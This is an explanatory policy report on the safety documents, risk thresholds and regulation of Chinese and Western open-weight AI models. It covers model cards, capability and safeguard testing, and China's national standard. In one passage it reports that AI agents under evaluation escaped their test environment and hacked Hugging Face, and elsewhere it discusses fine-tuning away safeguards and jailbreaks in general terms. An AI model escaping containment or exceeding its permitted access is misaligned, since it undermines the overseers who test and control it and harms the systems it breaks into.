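# Safety documentation and risk commitments of Chinese and Western open-weight AI developers

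## Open-weight models and the safety documents that come with them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that training produces, hundreds of billions in a large model, and they determine how the model responds to an input. Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek now publish many of the strongest open-weight models. They usually publish less evidence about safety than OpenAI or Google do for their own open models. It is hard to judge how much this difference reveals about the models themselves, and the answer depends partly on what developers can still control after they release the weights.

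A closed model runs only on machines the developer controls, and outsiders reach it through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests). Licences and degrees of disclosure vary between open-weight and closed models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, uses "open" for models whose weights people can freely download, use and modify, and notes that few developers also share training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

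### What the developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, turn customers away and change the model quickly. If it publishes the weights, it loses most of this control over copies on other people's machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), by a group that includes researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper appeared. OpenAI could take down its own copy, but the others would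 keep working.

When users self-host a model, running the downloaded weights on their own or rented machines, the developer also has no general way to monitor what it does or to enforce a usage policy.

Users can also tamper with a downloaded model by altering its weights, for example through further training (fine-tuning), so that its safeguards weaken or disappear. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make this difficult. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, work on both open and closed models. Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, which exposes those models to some of the same attacks, but the owner of a closed model can respond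 after an attack. Releasing the weights gives up that ability, but it lets outsiders study a model closely, as independent safety researchers did with DeepSeek's R1.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it through a staged release, giving limited access first to allow time to notice unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards. Moonshot released its latest model in that order, whatever its motive. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model was available on Moonshot's API on October 23, with full weights promised by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on November 5. For less than two weeks, only Moonshot could run the model.

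### Four kinds of document

A developer cannot recall an open model, so it has to write down most of what it knows about the risks by the day of release. Four kinds of document record this information, and each should cover a different question.

| Document | Usual contents | Question it should answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | Intended uses, test results, known limits | What is the model for, and where does it fail? |
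| System card | A long model card centred on safety, often covering the protections around the model as well | Which serious harms did the developer test for, and what did it find? |
| Technical report | Architecture, training methods, data, benchmark scores | How did the developer build the model? |
| Frontier safety framework | Severe risks, the thresholds at which they become unacceptable, planned responses | What finding would stop a release? |

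A company should write its framework before it builds the model, because a threshold it picks after seeing the results doesn't constrain it. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments) promised to publish a framework. In the card, the company then reports how a particular model compared with the framework's thresholds.

Meta released the weights of its largest open model before publishing the full evaluation report. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta writes that it evaluated the model under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises the full report "soon". Anyone who wanted to read that report before deciding whether to build on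 the model had to wait, although the weights were already available to people who wanted to misuse them.

The names of these documents don't reliably indicate what they contain. On Hugging Face, where most developers publish weights, "Model card" is the label on a repository's front page, which may hold a long safety assessment or little beyond installation commands and benchmark scores. A technical report can describe a training run in great detail without mentioning misuse. Companies also announce models in launch posts, which are marketing that includes some data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) makes this point about Moonshot's October announcement and adds that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out.

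Even a careful model card can omit information that readers need. Casper and colleagues investigated why filtering dangerous material out of training data seems to work for some models and fail for others, but they could not make precise comparisons because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and Chinese models, that many leading models perform differently under independent testing than in their developers' own reports. That finding concerned capability scores, but it is a reason to treat any self-reported result with some caution.

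### What the tests measure

Safety documents mix two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures how well a model can perform tasks, including dangerous ones. According to Maier, for example, Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software) and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. A safeguard evaluation measures whether a model or service refuses or blocks harmful requests. For the same model, a tester might ask for an exploit in plain words, then ask again using a series of jailbreaks, and count the refusals.

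A weak model that answers everything will fail a safeguard evaluation while posing little danger, and a very capable model that always refuses will pass. The capable model's dangerous abilities are still in its weights, so anyone who can train the refusals away can use them. For open-weight models, capability evaluations are therefore more important than refusal rates. Casper and colleagues want developers to also test models after tampering, because a determined attacker would use a tampered version.

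Safeguards also differ in whether they come with a downloaded model. Model-level safeguards, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests, are part of the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was going to publish the weights, and every copy retains the effects of that training until someone tampers with the weights. System-level safeguards run on the host's servers and are not included in the download. A typical one is a classifier that checks each prompt and blocks harmful requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, before they reach the model.

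A guard model is a separate, usually small model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A developer can publish one alongside its main model, which helps companies building legitimate products but does not restrain a user who chooses not to run it. Casper and colleagues call external filters of this sort trivial to disable.

### The developers and their current models

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing-based spinoff of Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models. The newest GLM model in Hugging Face's autumn figures is GLM-5.3, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters and the company's own licence. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 in October. Brand and Lambert (2026),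 in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give its size as 552 billion parameters and note that it has the very permissive MIT licence while other licences are becoming more restrictive.

Unlike the other three, Alibaba offers models in a wide range of sizes, from tiny to very large, under the Qwen name. The current favourite, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August and is relatively small. In July, Alibaba previewed a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to publish the weights, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China Focus* (2026).

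The large American companies keep their best models closed. OpenAI's main open model is still gpt-oss-120b, which dates from August 2025 and is several generations behind the GPT-6 models the company sells. Google publishes the Gemma family alongside its closed Gemini models.

Meta, for years the leading Western publisher of open weights through its Llama models, is again publishing strong open models, but not its strongest. It introduced the first Muse Spark in April 2026, and on October 15 it published weights for a version of it, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, under a licence with limited commercial terms. Three days earlier, *Muse Wonder* (2026) had announced what Meta called its most capable models, available through its API and its coding product. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) describes the smaller Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter open model that fits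 on a single consumer graphics card and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Two other Western developers are relevant, Mistral and NVIDIA. When Meinhardt and colleagues listed the 25 top-scoring open models in December 2025, the only non-Chinese ones were gpt-oss-120b and a model from Mistral, a French company that released another model this autumn. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron models, most recently Nemotron 3.5 Super, and releases most of its training data, which is more than most developers do. Other companies also develop open models (Xiaomi had the top-ranked one for a few days in October), but these nine account for most of the documents worth comparing.

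Moonshot publishes the weights of its flagship model, while OpenAI, Google and Meta publish the weights of models at least a step below their flagships. A stronger model needs more safety evidence, so a thin safety document is a bigger omission for a Chinese flagship than for a small Western model.

### How widely people use them

By most counts, Chinese models lead in downloads, and Alibaba accounts for much of that lead. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. The periods differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

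Downloads are a crude measure, since one engineer's automated system can fetch the same file many times. Derivatives, the models that other people build from published weights, better show what developers rely on. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, put Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000 in March. By August the platform counted 151,448, according to Constellation Research, 2.6 times Meta's total and well above Google's 82,506. The autumn figure is above 170,000, while Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000. On actual use, *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in one week of November on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. People's Daily is a state newspaper celebrating a national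 success, but earlier OpenRouter data was consistent with its report.

These totals overstate the reach of the largest models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report, notes that models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for about 1%. Questions about severe misuse mostly concern these largest models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Z.ai and Moonshot had quite limited adoption despite the attention they attracted in 2025.

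The small share still matters because many American models are built on Chinese ones. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, so anything a Chinese developer failed to test can end up in a product with an American name. The share also matters because the largest open models perform almost as well as the best closed ones. Willison reports that the evaluator Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 in October, against 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both closed. Hugging Face estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by two to five months. The gap is much larger in some fields. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

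### Comparing like with like

Closed models are a reasonable basis for judging an open model's capability but a misleading one for judging its safety, because a hosted service such as ChatGPT has classifiers, monitoring and account bans around the model that a download cannot include. If Kimi K3.1 Pro answers more harmful requests than ChatGPT does, some of the gap may come from Moonshot's choices and some from publishing the weights, and the score alone is not enough to tell how much comes from each. A fair safety comparison is between open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open, or Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, and any comparison with a closed model should be labelled as such.

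Even two open-weight models can be poorly matched for comparison. gpt-oss-120b is more than a year older than Kimi K3.1 Pro and a small fraction of its size, so a difference between them may reflect age or scale as much as national differences in practice. Results also depend on how a tester accessed the model. Tests run through Moonshot's own API may measure the company's filters along with Kimi's weights, while a downloaded copy includes only the weights.

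## The view that missing safety documents point to weaker safety

People who take missing safety documents as a warning sign think that a developer who releases an open model without any safety results often has none to publish. They expect an undocumented model to be less safe, on average, than a well-documented one of similar size, age and ability. They also think the omission matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't fix mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded.

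### What a published result establishes

A company that never ran a test can't report results for it without inventing them. A detailed report also gives outsiders something specific to dispute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies an open model called Beam, covers four severe risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. Beam's developer rates the model's effect as "Limited" in all four. For biology, the report compares Beam with twelve other open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. On a test called World-Class Biology, one frontier model checked whether each answer was a refusal, and a jury of three open models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) graded whether it was correct. Because the report explains this grading, readers who doubt that general-purpose models can mark biology answers reliably can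 challenge the method.

Few Chinese releases come with comparable safety documents. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so these figures don't show how far those companies are behind Western developers.

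One objection to this view is that a company can test its models without publishing the results. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it anonymised most of the results. Anonymised scores don't help anyone choose between two models, but they show that a model can be tested without the public hearing about it.

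The objection weakens the inference but doesn't defeat it. A developer that hasn't tested has no results to publish, so as long as some developers that test also publish, silence makes it more likely that a developer didn't test. Silence is strong evidence only if publishing is common among developers that test. If 50 out of 100 developers test for severe risks and 80% of those 50 publish, 60 developers are silent, and 10 of them, or one in six, have tested. If only 10% publish, 95 are silent, and 45 of them, or almost half, have tested. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows which case is closer to theirs.

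There is some indirect evidence on how much Chinese developers test for safety. After this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority. Several people interviewed for the report argued that US limits on computing power leave these companies with less of it for testing. They want Washington to lift the limits, so they had a reason to make this argument. Still, it would be a strange argument to make if the companies were testing as much as their American competitors without publishing the results.

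### What a threshold adds

Outsiders can't tell from a test result alone what the developer would have done if the result had been worse. To know that, they need a threshold that the developer set beforehand. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If independent testers later find that a model it has released does this, they can show that the company either missed the danger or broke its promise. Without the promise, they can show only that the model is dangerous, and the company can answer that it never considered this a reason to withhold a model.

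The safety nonprofit SaferAI reported this summer that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer reporters' questions. SaferAI's finding may be alarming, but Z.ai had stated no standard against which to judge the model.

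Companies can also publish thresholds and test results without acting on them, or act on results that turn out to be wrong. The clearest recent case involves closed models from OpenAI, which documents its models at length. This summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the incident showed the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* adds that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company moved the work to other teams and hasn't said who now signs off on the assessments. Among developers of open models, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full report, so outsiders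 couldn't check its statement that the model had met its thresholds.

Defenders of disclosure can fairly reply that outsiders could recognise these failures because the companies had said what they intended to do. But this only shows that published thresholds make a developer easier to hold to account. They make its models safer only if someone inside the company can stop a launch, which a document can't prove.

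### Testing after the weights are out

When a developer publishes neither results nor thresholds, someone else has to test the model, usually after its release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8. For those 22 days, anyone could download one of the world's most capable open models, but no government assessment of it was available. If CAISI had found a serious problem, it would have been too late to prevent the downloads already made.

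Government testers can report quickly when their superiors let them. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who worked on AI diplomacy recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. British and American testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. Kimi K3 was also the first Chinese model that UK AISI had assessed on its own.

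The companies that host models don't reliably make up for missing safety documents either. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the risk assessment to the customer. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reports that it covers only closed models so far. If a developer publishes no safety document, a business may therefore start using a model that nobody has tested for severe risks.

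*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on release policy, proposes tiers of openness in which a developer must earn a wider release through rigorous risk assessment and "demonstrated safety". Under such a rule, a developer with no evidence of safety would have to keep its most capable models closed, or at least restrict access to them, until it had some.

### Why the cost rises near the frontier

Missing safety documents don't matter much for a weak model, but they matter more as open models catch up with closed ones, which is happening quickly in cyber work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

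Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that an open model can be the most dangerous without being the most capable, telling reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A model that is a few months behind the leaders but helps with any request may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. Papadatos also thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

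Hugging Face's experience is the best argument against Papadatos. When its staff investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, they first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and then turned to GLM-5.2, which helped. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, says that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, takes the episode as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. The episode does show that refusals can hurt defenders, but it gives no reason to leave a model undocumented, since a defender choosing a model in an emergency would also like to know what it can do.

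Brockman's warning concerned the next model in the series. In *The Defender's Window*, a blog post from mid-August 2026, he wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since released open models only a few months behind the frontier. He expected one due at the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3. The post doesn't mention safety documents. It supports the argument from disclosure only indirectly, because not knowing how well a developer tested an open model is worse if the model can speed up attacks.

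GLM-5.3 also shows why a developer can't rely on its tests of an earlier model. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on hardened software, Z.ai measured 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai achieved this solely by fine-tuning the same base model, and hadn't intended to improve its exploit-writing by so much. The same article suggests that the threat may be smaller than the alarm implies. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. But Kimi K3 had scored only 32.2% in Z.ai's comparison, well below GLM-5.3, so its result in the joint tests offers limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

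Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded in late July to reports that US officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he considers it irrelevant to that worry whether the weights are open. His second worry is misuse. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, whatever country they come from, because developers lose control of the weights. He is particularly concerned that a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

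Amodei argues that whether open models pose a greater risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and he wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He doesn't treat missing documents as proof of danger. His position seems to me the most defensible version of the view, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what Chinese companies do in private.

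### From testing to restrictions

The Just Security article proposes policy responses to the disclosure gap, starting with more government testing. CAISI and its counterparts in allied countries would regularly assess new Chinese models and publish the results. The article argues that CAISI could do this on $60 million a year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, would then write standards for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hidden backdoors, the hijacking of AI agents and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Compliance would be voluntary at first, but cloud providers and large customers might adopt the standards, and federal buyers could later require them.

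The restrictions would come last and be based on the test results. The Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting particular Chinese models, as it barred Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, or write a rule for a whole category, as it did for Chinese connected cars in 2025. The author opposes an immediate ban, partly because nobody can recall downloaded weights and partly because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions can keep capable models from malicious users elsewhere, as he suggests in an interview with Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

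The case for testing is stronger than Just Security's supporting claim that American developers test rigorously and publish extensively while Chinese developers "do neither". The part about Chinese developers goes too far, since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cyber benchmarks and, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported, delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. The proposed standards also mix ideology with security risks. A model that repeats Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square would fail on ideology even if it were useless to someone planning an attack.

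### Critics with something to gain

The same article calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers" through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Chinese readers can therefore easily dismiss the safety argument as a pretext. Tighter chip controls could also be self-defeating if the people Asia Society spoke to are right that chip limits leave less computing power for safety tests.

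OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest too, since cheap open models compete with the closed ones they sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, and Brockman's post recommends its security products, though he says that competitors' tools would also do. Distrust of both companies runs deep in China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone and doesn't trust either company to provide it. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry answered with the word "fearmongering" and state media with "Cold War playbook", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

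In response to the charge, Amodei writes that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American companies from competition, and he opposes one. The tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's models. However, he supports chip controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it also signed an industry letter in July supporting open weights. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asks whether that support is genuine.

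A critic's motives matter more when the claim is hard to check. Anyone can check whether Z.ai published a safety framework, so it makes no difference who points out that it didn't. Brockman's forecast about GLM-5.3 was harder to check when he made it, so his employer's interests are a good reason for caution. SaferAI is a nonprofit with no competing model to sell, which makes its results more credible, but they still need checking.

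### What would count against the view

The strongest evidence against this view would be independent tests showing that open models with little safety documentation are as safe as closely matched models with thorough documentation. The tests would need to cover dangerous abilities as well as refusals.

An older test by the software company Holistic AI suggests that such a comparison might not support the view. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, resisted every jailbreak attempt, as did Claude 4.5, which is closed. Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%. If MiniMax and Moonshot had published equally little about safety, readers could not have predicted that difference from their documents. However, the test measured only resistance to jailbreak prompts, and Holistic AI sells AI governance software.

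Evidence from inside the companies could also weaken this view. If Chinese developers' records showed that they had routinely tested for severe risks before launch, and had delayed or altered models because of the results, their lack of published documents would suggest a habit of secrecy rather than weaker safety. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is one public example of such conduct. Evidence that Western developers often released open models that exceeded their own risk thresholds would also weaken the view, because their documents would then be a poor guide to their decisions.

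Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, raises a different difficulty in Hall's article. He says safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. If he is right, two companies could download the same well-documented model and face very different risks, depending on what they connect it to.

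## The view that Chinese developers follow a different safety system

People in China's AI industry defend themselves with an argument similar to Ghosh's point about the system around a model. In February 2026, industry insiders said that Chinese companies mitigate AI risks in their own way and that critics shouldn't judge them through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. If they are right, a missing safety document is weaker evidence of missing safety work in China than in the West, because Chinese companies do that work for regulators and have little reason to describe it in a model card.

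The insiders had a commercial reason to speak up. More than ten countries had banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*, an AI-assisted news summary from tech360.tv. The same summary includes a dissenting view from Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, who said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety work in China and that most computing power was going to training.

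Other people in China have made arguments more specific than an appeal to cultural context, which is hard to test. Dai Jiarun of Fudan University, who co-founded a lab that builds tools for testing AI safety, told the South China Morning Post that "openness is not the fundamental aspect of AI risk" (*What a visit to China's AI labs reveals*, 2026). Dai thinks a model's capabilities, its running costs and the access it is given matter more. Wang Weiqiang, who heads model safety at Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, pointed to the strict risk controls required in finance and medicine.

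The podcaster Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he guesses that companies publish so little about safety because they and officials have settled on a division of labour, in which the government sets the standards and a company that published its own would be overstepping. Labenz doesn't name the people he met, so readers can't check what they told him. But they can test his guess against the government's standards, which are public and, if he is right, should cover the severe risks that Western companies address in their frameworks.

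### What the law asks of a service

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, endangers national security or damages the national image, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. In practice, companies have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter the model's answers.

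A provider whose service could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials review the service first, then national officials do. Labenz reports that companies deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily, and that the agency kept them from launching their chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards.

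The 2023 delay is the best evidence for the industry's case because it showed that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can delay launches across the industry. A Western company's framework, by contrast, works only if the company is willing to stop its own launch.

### The national standard

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests that the government expects a service to pass. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but officials use it in registration, so a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to get approval. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, but Z.ai and Moonshot did not.

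The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. A tester needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with a minimum number for each type.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
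| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and loss of privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

To test a model, assessors have people check its answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank. They also check its answers to at least 1,000 questions automatically. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

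Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid every mention of China.

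The standard also bars companies from using a training data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". Companies must also regularly check their models for backdoors, which few Western model cards discuss.

All the tests of a model's answers are safeguard evaluations or quality checks, and none measures how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. None of the 31 types explicitly includes biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Assessors could count a question about a pathogen under terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require them to ask one. The 90% pass mark also suits offensive content better than severe misuse. A model can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, which would be alarming if the questions were about making nerve agents.

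The results mostly stay with the company and the regulator. A provider must tell the public who its service is suitable for, describe its limitations and summarize which models it uses, but the standard's transparency section doesn't require it to publish a test score. Registration therefore shows that a service satisfied the authorities, but not how well its model performed on the tests. CSET also doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

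### Whether the rules reach downloadable weights

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The national standard has a similar scope, defining a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, such as a chatbot or an API. A company that uploads model weights to Hugging Face isn't obviously offering a service in either sense, and neither document requires the weights to pass a test before release.

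The rules still affect the weights indirectly. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run public services in China, and the standard's 90% threshold applies to the model's own output, before any filter changes it. A company therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and that training carries over if it publishes the same weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built into their weights.

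The standard also requires system-level safeguards, which aren't included when someone downloads a model. Providers must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited content. One section covers models that run on a user's device and requires the provider to push security patches and new keyword lists when the device goes online, but a developer can't push updates to a copy of GLM-5.3 that someone else has downloaded.

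In China, anyone who turns an open model into a public service takes on a provider's duties. Huawei and Zhejiang University adapted DeepSeek's R1 into a version that Huawei called "nearly 100 percent successful" at preventing discussion of politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek was apparently not involved in the project, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

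This approach is reasonable if the largest models are too expensive for most individuals to run, so that most people use them through a business that officials can regulate. Labenz thinks American critics dismiss this point too quickly. He also thinks Chinese officials believe they could undo a release at home by pressing cloud companies, removing the model from Chinese sites and tracing unregistered operators by their electricity use. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes similar confidence that Beijing could handle a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible.

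Labenz points out that no other government can do this. A German company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets whatever Moonshot trained into the model, but no Chinese regulator watches how the company uses it. The registration system is therefore a weak substitute for a published safety assessment for users outside China. Labenz calls this a blind spot in Chinese thinking, because a pathogen made with a Chinese model abroad could still reach China.

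A newer rule may cover more of the development process. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued final measures on AI ethics. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the measures require companies to set up ethics committees that review projects in advance. Such a committee could object to a model before the company decides whether to publish its weights, but its members would be judging their own employer's work.

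### CAICT's assessments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs a separate, voluntary testing programme. It began in 2024 and recruits companies with the help of an industry alliance. For the first round of 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July and promised certificates and public results.

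The 2026 tests cover much more than chatbots. ChinAI highlights tests of coding model security, the trustworthiness of model development platforms, AI smartphone safety and AI agent behaviour. In February CAICT had also released version 2.0 of its safety benchmark, which previously covered harmful content, adversarial attacks and applications. The new version focuses much more on frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing group Concordia AI.

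CAICT has been willing to report unfavorable results in earlier rounds. In July 2025 it released assessments of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Separately, CAICT said that one Chinese reasoning model, which it didn't name, had a rate of harmful output that rose by 200% under attacks designed to induce harmful answers.

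CAICT anonymised most of its results, and since taking part is voluntary, a developer who expects a bad one can stay away.

### A Chinese framework for severe risks

China also has a detailed framework for severe risks, but the research laboratory that wrote it cannot make companies follow it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Concordia AI and the government-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published the framework in July 2025, during the World AI Conference. It resembles the frontier safety frameworks of Western companies more closely than the national standard does.

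The framework assesses each risk by where someone deploys a model, who might cause harm with it and which of its capabilities would help them. It sets a yellow line as an early warning for each risk and a red line where the danger becomes one the laboratory considers intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

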